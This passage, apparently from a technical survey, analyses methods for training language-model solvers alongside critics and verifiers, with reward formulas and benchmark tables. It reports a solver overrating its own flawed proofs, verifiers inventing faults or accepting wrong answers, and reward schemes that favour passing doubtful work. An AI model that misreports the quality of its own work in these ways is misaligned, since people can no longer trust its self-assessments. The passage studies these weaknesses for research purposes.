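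The critic is rewarded even when a retry succeeds by luck. This adds noise but shouldn't favour useless tips, because GRPO compares critiques written for the same task, and luck helps all of them about equally. The critic also has less to learn from as the solver improves, which is a bigger problem. The solver makes eight first attempts at each task, and only the failures get a critique. If it succeeded 90% of the time on every task, only about 19% of tasks would produce the two or more critiques needed for a comparison. In practice, failures cluster on hard tasks, so fewer critiques are left without another to compare against. During training on ALFWorld, the solver's average reward rose from about 40% to over 90%, and the critic's rose from about 26% to about 60%.

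Lin and colleagues compute advantages separately for the solver and the critic because their rewards measure different things. In their pseudocode, the solver's first attempts and retries at a task share one group. If two of the eight first attempts and all six retries succeed, the group has 8 successes out of 14, and each successful retry gets a positive advantage. This avoids the problem that RLTF solved with its first-turn baseline, which was that the solver learned nothing from second answers when they all succeeded.

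### The reweighting ratio

To train the solver to succeed without tips, ICRL removes them from the prompt and treats the retry as an answer to the bare task. It multiplies each token's contribution to training by

w = π(token | question) ÷ π(token | question, critique)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the retry, and both come from the weights that generated the retry. ICRL caps the ratio at 2.

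Suppose the solver has picked up the apple and types the command to go to the fridge. With the tips in its prompt, it gives "fridge" a probability of 0.90. Without them, the sink is more likely and "fridge" gets only 0.09. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.10, so this token counts for a tenth of its normal weight. The word "take", which the solver typed earlier to pick up the apple, had a probability of 0.98 with the tips and 0.96 without them. Its ratio is 0.98, so it counts almost fully.

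Lin and colleagues give less weight to "fridge", even though it is the lesson the solver needs to learn, because they want to avoid training the solver to behave as if it had tips that it won't have later. If a tip had said that the apple was on countertop 3, going straight there without the tip would be a lucky guess. But the ratio can't be used to distinguish a fact about this one kitchen from a rule that holds in every kitchen, since both lead to actions that are improbable without the tips.

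In fact, apart from the cap, the ratio cancels the critique's direct effect on the choice of each token. Let g be the push that a token gives to the weights. Averaged over everything the solver might write at that point,

Σ π(token | question, critique) · w · g(token) = Σ π(token | question) · g(token)

The tips make "fridge" ten times as frequent, but the ratio makes each occurrence count a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel. A retry can still help because it takes the solver into situations it rarely reaches alone, such as holding a cooled apple, and can provide a success on a task where every first attempt failed. The correction is incomplete because each token gets credit for how the retry ended, which also depends on the tips the solver had for the remaining steps. An exact correction would need the ratio for the whole retry, which would run into the same extreme values as in RLTF.

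On ALFWorld, the ratio started below 1 and rose steadily during training. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the solver was absorbing the corrections, but the ratio would also rise if the tips came to influence the solver's actions less.

An earlier method used the same ratio with nearly the opposite effect. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, had a solver retry mathematics problems that it had failed in every attempt, with its own wrong answers in the prompt as a warning. They passed the ratio r through the function r ÷ (r + γ), which gives each token a weight in the gradient of

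γr ÷ (r + γ)²

If γ were 0.1, for example, "fridge" would get a weight of 0.25 and "take" a weight of 0.08. The other method therefore gives more weight to tokens that depend on the hint, while ICRL gives them less. That other method beat ordinary GRPO by 5.0 points across six mathematics benchmarks, so it is unclear which tokens should count most.

### First attempts after training

The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B without any critique at inference. The search tasks are questions that require several searches to answer. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that also trains on revisions guided by critiques but doesn't train its critic.

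| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 82.5 | 71.5 | 33.0 | 68.3 | 63.8 |
| Critique-GRPO | 90.5 | 73.5 | 36.4 | 73.3 | 68.4 |
| ICRL without reweighting | 88.0 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 74.2 | 67.8 |
| ICRL | 90.5 | 76.0 | 37.5 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

ICRL beats GRPO by 6.0 points on average, but loses about a third of that gain without the reweighting. Normalising the solver's and critic's rewards together, instead of separately, lowers ICRL's average to 68.4.

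ICRL's gain over Critique-GRPO is much smaller, at 1.4 points, and it has no gain on ALFWorld. Without reweighting, ICRL does slightly worse than Critique-GRPO on everything except mathematics. Training the critic may therefore do little to improve first attempts, even if it improves the self-critique loop.

Some of ICRL's gain over GRPO could come from extra practice, because its solver gets a second try at every task it fails and Lin and colleagues don't report a GRPO run with the same number of attempts. Tang and colleagues did include such a control for their own method. Retrying without a hint scored 7.3 points lower than retrying with one, and slightly lower than ordinary GRPO. That makes extra practice a less likely explanation for ICRL's gain, though Tang and colleagues used a different solver and different hints.

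The mathematics scores may not be fully comparable either. ICRL's 65.1% on AIME24 must be an average over several tries, because no single try at 30 problems can give that score. The scores for GRPO and Critique-GRPO, 50.0% and 60.0%, correspond to exactly 15 and 18 problems and may come from single tries.

### Why the ratio helped here but not in RLTF

Song and colleagues left importance weights out of RLTF because the weights made training unstable. Their experiments, like ICRL, used a ratio for each token. They used the extreme ratios for whole answers only in their analysis, so those ratios don't explain the difference between RLTF and ICRL.

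RLTF differs from ICRL in what it clips. RLTF's ratio compares the current solver without the critique to the earlier solver with it, so it combines the effect of removing the critique with the effect of training. Song and colleagues tried two ways of clipping this combined ratio to a band around 1. In the example above, "fridge" starts with a ratio of 0.10, far below a band of, say, 0.8 to 1.2. One variant would raise its weight to 0.8, undoing most of the correction. The other would stop the token from contributing whenever the answer did worse than average.

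ICRL splits the ratio into two parts. The part due to the critique, w, has a cap but no lower limit, so "fridge" keeps its weight of 0.10. The usual GRPO clipping applies only to the part due to training, which starts at 1 for every token.

The prompts also differ. When RLTF's solver revises, its prompt contains its previous answer and a critique from a much larger model. If the critique gives away the correct answer, the solver may assign that answer a very high probability with the critique and a very low one without it. ICRL's solver gets only a few short tips from a critic that shares its weights, so its retries are probably closer to what it would have written without them.

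Nobody has tested these explanations by using one method's clipping or prompts in the other. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because in mathematics, which both groups tested, reweighting added only 1.1 points to ICRL's score, compared with 2.5 on ALFWorld and 3.0 on WebShop.

### Swapping the critic

Lin and colleagues then kept the trained 8-billion-parameter solver the same and changed only the critic that advised it. The baseline for the retained shares below is the GRPO solver, which scored 82.5 on ALFWorld and 71.5 on WebShop.

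| Critic | ALFWorld | WebShop | Share retained without it, ALFWorld | Share retained without it, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 90.5 | 76.0 | | |
| The solver's own weights | 95.0 | 78.5 | 64% | 64% |
| Separate Qwen3-32B | 94.5 | 80.0 | 67% | 53% |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter model | 95.0 | 79.0 | 64% | 60% |

The trained-in critic does about as well as critics two and a half to four times its size and writes far shorter comments. The scores differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test tasks per environment. If so, the critics differ by at most one task on ALFWorld and three on WebShop, which is too small a difference to rank them.

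The solver's first attempt scores lower than every version with a critic. ICRL has therefore trained the critic's skill into the solver more completely than the improvement that comes from receiving criticism. The first attempt retains 92% to 97% of the gain over the untrained model, but ordinary reward training achieves most of that gain on these tasks.

The comparison gives the trained-in critic an advantage, because the solver had practised with its tips and the larger models had not been trained to advise this solver. A 32-billion-parameter critic trained in the same way might do better.

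The environment detects when an attempt has failed, and the critic's prompt includes this result and the reward. The critic therefore only has to identify what went wrong, not judge whether the answer is right. In WebShop, the simulator compares the purchase with a list of required features and prices. A real shop wouldn't tell the agent that it had bought the wrong item or reset for another attempt.

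Because the loop retries only failed tasks, the score can't go down, and even a useless critic could appear to help. The swap test doesn't include a retry without a critique, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from trying again. If every ALFWorld task had the same 90.5% chance of success, a retry without a critique would raise the score to 99%, higher than with any critic in the table. It would add nothing if the failed tasks were ones the solver can never do alone.

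A separate experiment with several rounds suggests that the critiques add something beyond retries. The GRPO solver improved only gradually with repeated attempts, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the extra chances to succeed. ICRL gained more from each round. It reached 98% on ALFWorld by the third round, and over the rounds tested it rose from 76% to over 83.5% on WebShop and from about 37.5% to 45% on the search tasks. However, the two solvers fail on different tasks, so the GRPO results don't show how much ICRL's solver would improve by retrying without critiques.

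With more rounds, the first attempt also retains a smaller share of the gain over GRPO. Measured against the final scores in that experiment, the share is 52% on ALFWorld and about 38% on both WebShop and the search tasks.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares second attempts with and without a critique for ECHO, a similar method in which the critic has its own weights. On WebShop and on SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, a second attempt without a critique changed the average reward by 0.2 to 0.8 points, while one with a critique raised it by 2.8 to 7.5 points. This is good evidence that the critiques themselves help.

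ECHO's test doesn't show how much ICRL gains from retries, though. It repeated every task, including those already solved, and a fresh attempt by the same model should on average score the same as the first. A loop that repeats only failures and keeps its successes would gain more from luck.

### Critics that fall behind their solver

Lin and colleagues train the critic during the run partly because they expect a fixed critic's feedback to become less useful as the solver improves. A solver new to ALFWorld needs feedback that the fridge cools things, but repeating this doesn't help once the solver has learned it.

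The method in that 2026 paper trains the critic while the solver stays fixed, then trains the solver on revisions guided by the updated critic. It alternates between the two because advice that was once too hard for the solver to follow may become useful as the solver improves.

ECHO updates both at every step. The solver makes one attempt, the critic writes eight critiques of it, and the solver makes a new attempt with each. The critic's reward depends on the score before the critique, s₀, and after it, s₁:

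r = ln( (1 − s₀ + 0.1) ÷ (1 − s₁ + 0.1) )

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. This encourages the critic to look for the small faults that remain once the solver is nearly right.

To test whether critics go stale, Li, Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen critic.

| Solver and environment | Reward only (GRPO) | ECHO, frozen critic | ECHO |
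|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

Freezing the critic lowered every score, and on SciWorld both solvers did much worse than with no critic. But a critic frozen from the start also never learns to write useful critiques, so the drop could come from its lack of training rather than from staleness. Freezing the critic halfway through training would distinguish between these two causes.

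Other measurements do suggest that the solver's needs change. Its typical errors shifted during training, and so did the trained critic's advice. On WebShop, general guidance fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late, while comments on specific errors rose from 13% to 42%. The frozen critic also did well early on WebShop but later fell behind, as one would expect if its advice had become outdated.

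A critic that only scores answers may stay useful for longer as the solver trains than one that gives advice. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen scoring critic ranked a solver's attempts about equally well throughout training, except in one run where the solver stopped finishing most of its answers. However, the best cutoff between good and bad scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.64, so a fixed cutoff would have become unreliable.

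*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a solver, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to answer questions about sound recordings. The critic, a copy of the solver, listens to the same recording and compares the reasoning in pairs of answers. Each answer's share of wins is added to its reward for being correct. Every 200 steps, a copy of the current solver replaces the critic, unless the solver's accuracy on a batch of training questions has fallen. The critic writes no feedback for the solver and is not used at inference, so there is no retained share to calculate.

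| Critic during training | Accuracy on MMAU test-mini |
|---|---|
| None, reward for correct answers only | 74.6 |
| Fixed external judge | 75.1 |
| Copy refreshed every 50 steps | 74.6 |
| Copy refreshed every 100 steps | 75.6 |
| Copy refreshed every 200 steps | 76.1 |
| Copy refreshed every 500 steps | 76.0 |
| Copy refreshed every 1,000 steps | 75.1 |

The refreshed copy ended one point above the fixed judge and stayed ahead at every checkpoint in the second half of training. This is weak evidence for refreshing because each setting had only one training run, Fan and colleagues compared the refresh intervals on the test itself, and the fixed judge was a different model. The results for different intervals avoid the last problem and suggest that a critic can be refreshed too often as well as too rarely.

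ICRL's critic shares the solver's weights, so it changes at every step, yet Lin and colleagues report stable training. A likely reason is that the environment sets the solver's reward. When the critic changes, the solver gets different advice, but what counts as success stays the same. In AudioRSI, the critic's judgments are part of the reward, so each refresh of the critic changes what the solver is rewarded for.

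## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof writer trained to grade its own proofs

ICRL's environment detects when an attempt has failed, so its critic only has to explain why. A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose has no such automatic check, and even a correct final answer can rest on faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write competition proofs and judge them itself.

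DeepSeekMath-V2 reports that its solver could improve a proof when a separate verifier pointed out the faults. But when a prompt asked for a proof and an assessment of it in the same response, the solver tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The paper doesn't say how often this happened. The comparison also involves two differences, since the verifier had been trained to grade and it read the proof in a fresh call. The solver might have been a stricter judge if it had reread its proof in a separate call.

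### The verifier and the meta-verifier

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

The verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, then writes an analysis and gives a score s′. If the analysis follows the required format, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score.

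Under this reward, if the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier earns full reward for scoring it 0 even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. A solver given that feedback would try to repair a correct step. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses on whether the reported faults are real and justify the score, and trained a meta-verifier to do the same. They multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported only by invented faults earns nothing. Wu and Raghunathan later tested a substitute for the meta-verifier.

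The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. The true improvement may be smaller, because training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ratings from the meta-verifier.

As the solver got better, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring completely.

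### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The solver starts from the verifier's weights, so it has already practised grading before it trains to write proofs. Its prompt includes the marking rules and tells it to find and fix as many faults as it can before answering. The response then contains a proof followed by a self-analysis in the verifier's format. If the format is right, the reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

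Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the solver gives itself, and m is the meta-verification rating (0, 0.5 or 1) of the self-analysis. The main cases are as follows.

| Proof and self-analysis | s | s′ | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof, rated as sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound proof, marked down for a fault that isn't there | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed proof, flaw admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
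| Fatally flawed proof, praised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

In the last row, m is 1 because the meta-verifier judges only the faults that an analysis reports. Its instructions count an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. A solver that falsely praises its proof therefore loses its reward only because its score is wrong. The penalty is milder when a proof has small errors and deserves 0.5, since the solver earns 0.62 for admitting them and 0.50 for claiming perfection.

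Even a weight of 0.24 matters a great deal on hard problems. Suppose the solver fails a problem in all eight attempts but correctly grades two of its proofs as failures. If only the proof were rewarded, every attempt would score 0 and GRPO would have no signal to train on. Here, the two correctly graded attempts get 0.24 and the others get 0. GRPO's normalisation gives each of the two an advantage of about +1.7, the same as if the gap had been 1 instead of 0.24.

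The reward does not train the solver to be cautious, though. Suppose the solver estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of being sound and is otherwise fatally flawed. Calling it sound yields 60% of the 0.24 on average, calling it flawed yields at most 40%, and scoring it 0.5 yields at most 50%. The best policy is to pass any proof that is more likely right than wrong, so a single favourable self-assessment is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

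The self-analysis also comes after the proof, so it can't improve the proof it describes. Any benefit to a first attempt has to come from how training changed the weights or from criticism in the solver's reasoning before it answers. A first attempt may already contain some self-criticism, as with the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained.

In the charts in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the solver's first attempts at 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national school competition average about 0.53, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, weighting each category by its number of problems. DeepSeek's own verifier graded all three, which may favour a solver trained to score well on it. Shao and colleagues report no solver trained on the proof score alone, so we can't tell what the self-analysis contributed.

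### Refinement over eight iterations

For harder problems, the solver tries again with its previous proof and self-analysis in the prompt. It stops when it gives its proof a perfect score or reaches a set limit. Shao and colleagues ran this loop on the 31 problems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist, with 32 independent runs per problem. The final verifier graded each proof by a majority vote over 32 analyses. The values below come from the paper's chart.

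| Limit on attempts in a run | Average score of a run's final proof | Score of the proof the solver rated best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no refinement) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The solver's self-assessments are informative, because the proof it rates highest scores well above the average. Refinement also uses them efficiently, since one run of up to eight attempts scores about as well as the best-rated of 32 separate first attempts. Raschka observes in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that the gains had not levelled off by the eighth iteration.

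A first attempt therefore scores only a little over half of what the same solver scores with its own criticism. The chart has no score for a solver without this training, so this fraction isn't a retained share. The token limit may account for much of the low first-attempt score. Shao and colleagues explain that the solver often identifies a proof as invalid but can't fix it within 128,000 tokens.

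### The high-compute search

The best results required far more checking. For each problem, the solver writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times in separate calls. It takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults, and writes a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per iteration. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 iterations. If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a problem that runs all 16 iterations takes more than half a million calls.

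Mathematicians graded the highest-ranked proofs. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and made minor errors in the other. It scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth.

Because a proof must pass 64 checks, even rare invented faults can often cause a sound proof to be rejected. If the solver wrongly faulted a sound proof in one reading out of a hundred, the proof would pass all 64 only about half the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). Training against invented faults therefore matters much more in this search than in a single check.

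One set of weights wrote and checked all the proofs. Raschka concludes that the separate verifier is essential in training but unnecessary at inference once the solver is strong enough. The search shows that the system can do very well without it. But Shao and colleagues never ran the same search with the dedicated verifier at equal compute, so a separate critic might have solved more problems or needed fewer checks. Moving the critic into the solver's weights meant that DeepSeek didn't have to run a second model, but it still had to make the calls to check the proofs.

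Those calls may account for much of the result. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a loop of checking and revising built from prompts alone. It too solved five of the six IMO problems, whether the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Picking the best of 32 separate solutions had given those models scores of only 21% to 38%. So a strong model can reach this level without special training in grading its own proofs, as long as it checks them in separate calls. DeepSeek's own model may still have needed that training.

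In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) later trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge university-level proofs. Adding a meta-verification reward, based on how well the model's analysis matched an expert's, raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 67.3% to 72.1%. Accepting a proof only if eight separate passes all approved it raised the share to 85.0%. Repetition helped more than the change in training, but if the eight passes had made their mistakes independently, they would have caught practically every invalid proof. The model evidently misses some errors repeatedly, and 64 checks by one set of weights presumably share this weakness.

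### Training only on self-verification

DeepSeek's reward always includes the quality of the proof. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that part in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Their solver answers mathematics problems, then judges in a separate call whether each answer is correct. Training rewards only the judgment, which a program checks against the reference answer. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the solver can't do well by always giving the same judgment.

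The table shows, for three sizes of Qwen2.5, the average first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the average answer length in tokens. The last column is for solvers that alternated between the two kinds of training.

| Solver | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for self-verification | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
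| 3 billion | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

A solver trained on self-verification, with no reward for correct answers, did about as well as one rewarded only for correct answers, and the largest self-verification solver used about a quarter of the tokens. Chen and colleagues think this training teaches a solver when a check is worthwhile, so it writes fewer useless ones. To support this, they gave solvers partial solutions with planted errors, and the one trained on self-verification recovered most often.

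The comparison omits scores for the untrained solvers, which is an important gap because equal results could mean that both methods worked or that neither did much. When the smallest solver answered each MATH500 problem 32 times and took the most common answer, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training on answers and 55.2% after training on self-verification. With gains of only two and three points, it is easy for the methods to look comparable. The averages also hide some differences, such as the 7-billion-parameter solver's score on AIME25, which was 18.1% after training on answers but only 11.7% after training on self-verification.

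Even so, the result helps explain why training on critiques alone hurt Critique-Coder. Chen and colleagues also rewarded only the verdict, but their solver judged answers it had just written and did not get worse. This suggests that Critique-Coder got worse because it judged another model's work, though it was trained on code and Chen and colleagues' solver on mathematics.

Chen and colleagues also argue that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. In their tests, training on answers barely changed how accurately the 1.5-billion-parameter solver judged another model's solutions, and it made the 3-billion-parameter solver less accurate. But the 7-billion-parameter solver improved from 64.5% to 68.8%, close to the 69.5% it reached with self-verification training. They tested nothing larger, so the claim may not hold for bigger models.

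### Criticism after every step

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write a short critique and a verdict after each step of its solution. The model first learned the format from critiques written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and correct verdicts on the final answer. After training, a user can turn the critiques off by changing the prompt, and so test directly how much the model needs them to solve problems.

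Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 41.2% before training and 39.1% after the model had learned to imitate GPT-5's critiques. After reinforcement learning, it was 48.3% with the critiques turned off and 49.6% with them on. Without writing critiques, the trained model kept 85% of its average gain over the original model, and 64% of its gain on AIME24. No run tested a reward for answers alone, and such a reward might account for most of the gain.

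As the solver improved, it became worse at judging final answers. It recognised 98.3% of its wrong answers after imitating GPT-5, but only 65.4% after the full training. It became better at checking individual steps, and the share of wrong steps it caught on AIME24 rose from 10.5% to 58.4%, as judged by GPT-5. Xu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to make one small model strong at both reasoning and criticism.

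A reward that ties the two together may help. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to give an answer and a verdict on it in a single response. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with a correct verdict and 0.5 with a wrong one, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 with a correct verdict and nothing otherwise. This is close to DeepSeek's scheme, except that misjudging a correct answer loses twice as much reward. Pan and colleagues report better answers and better verdicts than earlier methods that check in a separate call, with 51% to 71% of the training time. The verdict comes last, so a user who doesn't want it can stop the model early.

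### Proof writing in 2026

Later models have beaten DeepSeekMath-V2's five out of six at the IMO. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company RedNote, got a perfect score on that year's problems in July 2026. The best AI score a year earlier had been 35 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), an investor who gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot reported 42 out of 42 for all four. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score.

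University mathematics was harder for the models of mid-2026. Kong and colleagues tested them on 245 problems, after removing those that models solved too easily. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of those at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

The same models were unreliable critics, and in this test skill at writing proofs was a poor guide to skill at checking them. The best critic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected flawed proofs for sound reasons 55.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, but it rejected just 37.9% of flawed ones, even counting rejections for unsound reasons. These rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose ones that were hard to judge.

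## Verifier-in-the-loop training: first attempts compared with twenty rounds of checking

DeepSeek's verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. In May 2026, Wu and Raghunathan, of Carnegie Mellon University, trained a verifier without human grading, using problems with worked solutions. They then trained a solver with that verifier in the loop and scored it twice, on its first attempt and after up to twenty rounds of checking. The starting solver had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, so the results nearly isolate what the loop adds beyond that training.

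They call the two stages self-trained verification (STV) and verifier-in-the-loop training (ViL). The solver and the main verifier both start from Qwen3-8B.

### A verifier trained against a better-informed copy

A model that can't find the mistake in a solution will often find it when it has a correct solution in its prompt. STV turns this difference into a training signal. With x for the problem, y for the solver's attempt and s for the reference solution, the same base model fills two roles:

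student: V(v, f | x, y)

teacher: V(v, f | x, y, s)

As before, v is the verdict and f is the written feedback. Only the teacher has the reference solution in its prompt. The training is on-policy distillation, as in SDPO, except that it corrects a critique instead of an answer. A second objective rewards the student for correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without a reference solution.

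The student can learn in training which kinds of step tend to be wrong and apply that knowledge to new problems, but training cannot give it the answer to a problem it has never seen.

One of the paper's examples concerns a sequence whose first 2,020 terms are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020. Every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it, and the problem asks for the limit, rounded down. The solver took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010. But a term near the end of that list stays in the averaging window for longer, so it counts for more. The first term enters one average and the last enters 2,020. Weighting each term accordingly gives

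(1² + 2² + … + 2020²) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + 2020) = 1347

The untrained verifier accepted 1010, but the trained one rejected it on the grounds that repeated averaging leads to a different limit from the simple average. Its feedback included neither the weights nor the answer, so the solver still had to find the right method.

The untrained verifier's feedback could also be useless even when its verdict was right. In a counting problem, it rejected a wrong answer of 54, then wrote that 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and that the answer was correct. Training reduced such failures but didn't end them. In a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier rightly rejected the solver's answer, but it attributed the error to an elapsed time of 140 hours and then gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

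### Why the form of distillation mattered

Wu and Raghunathan tested their verifiers on hard problems from the DAPO collection, which they sorted by how often the untrained Qwen3-8B solved them. The model never solved the problems in the Hardest group and solved those in the Hard group less than a fifth of the time. Each group had about 150 problems after they removed near-duplicates, and they ran the loop 32 separate times on each problem.

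With the untrained solver, training the verifier with STV raised accuracy after the final round to as much as twice what the loop achieved with an untrained verifier. Of three other ways to train the verifier, reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only marginally, and fine-tuning on the teacher's written feedback brought no gain. The third, a substitute for DeepSeek's meta-verifier that used GPT-5.2's ratings as the reward, had little effect. DeepSeek had trained its own meta-verifier on expert ratings, so this result counts mainly against the cheaper substitute.

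Fine-tuning failed even though the feedback came from the same well-informed teacher. One explanation is the drift described earlier, which affects students trained only on a teacher's text. Another possible problem is that a teacher with the solution can say a count is wrong without showing how to tell, so a student that copies such statements may learn to make them without grounds. In on-policy distillation, the teacher still has the solution, but it judges text that the student might write.

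Copying a teacher's text has worked in other studies, so this result doesn't establish a general rule against it. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that, with careful tuning, training on text from several specialist teachers transferred their skills about as well as on-policy distillation did. It also cites work in which plain fine-tuning succeeded when the teacher and student shared a base model. STV's teacher and student share one too, so a shared base model isn't enough to make copying work. STV's outcome may differ because its teacher's prompt contains the reference solution.

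On science questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark, the gain from STV was even larger. The untrained solver's final score rose from 1.5% to 21.0% on the hardest group and from 11.4% to 42.4% on the hard group. Qwen3-235B, about thirty times the size, scored 8.0% and 23.6% on the same groups without verification, though it didn't have twenty rounds to improve its answer.

### Better verdicts and better feedback

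A verifier helps through its verdicts, which determine when to stop, and its written feedback, which describes what to fix. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with perfect ones taken from the known answers and varied only the feedback. On the Hard group, feedback from the untrained verifier raised the solver's score by 5.2 points over verdicts alone. Feedback from the trained verifier raised it by another 3.2 points.

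Written feedback therefore helps even when the solver is reliably told that its answer is wrong, and STV improves that feedback. But 5.2 of the 8.4 points did not require training the verifier. Perfect verdicts also hide the untrained verifier's most damaging fault, accepting wrong solutions.

That fault gets worse as the loop goes on, because every revision is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. If a verifier passes one flawed solution in ten, its errors are independent, and the solver keeps submitting flawed solutions, there is an 88% chance that the loop will have stopped on a wrong answer by the twentieth check. In the experiments, the untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed the same, whereas higher scores from the trained verifier went with higher accuracy. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the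 trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

### Training the solver inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan started the second stage from the reward-trained solver. Each ViL episode is a complete loop, and the reward depends only on whether the final solution is correct. Training changes the solver's weights but not the verifier's.

A fixed verifier can fall behind its solver, a risk ICRL was designed to avoid. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered scores on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier's error rate rose as the solver improved. The risk is probably smaller in ViL, where known answers set the reward and the verifier only gives advice and decides when to stop.

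The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The retained share uses the reward-trained solver's first attempt as its baseline.

| Problems | Reward-trained solver, first attempt | ViL solver, first attempt | ViL solver, up to 20 rounds | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 10.7 | 14.7 | 27.3 | 24% |
| Both groups | 23.7 | 31.2 | 43.3 | 38% |

On the Hardest problems, the ViL solver gained 4.0 points without the verifier and 16.6 points with it. On both groups together, it gained 7.5 and 19.6 points. If the two groups are equal in size, the solver's scores on the Hard group alone are about 37% at baseline, 48% without the verifier and 59% with it, so about 49% of the gain remains without the verifier. More of the gain therefore depends on the verifier in the Hardest group than in the Hard group.

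These shares are cleaner than ReLook's because they come from first attempts with no self-editing. They also use the stricter kind of baseline. The retained share for the Hardest problems would be about 54% instead of 24% if measured from the untrained Qwen3-8B, which by definition solved almost none of them. Ordinary reward training accounts for most of the difference.

### A first attempt that matches an older loop

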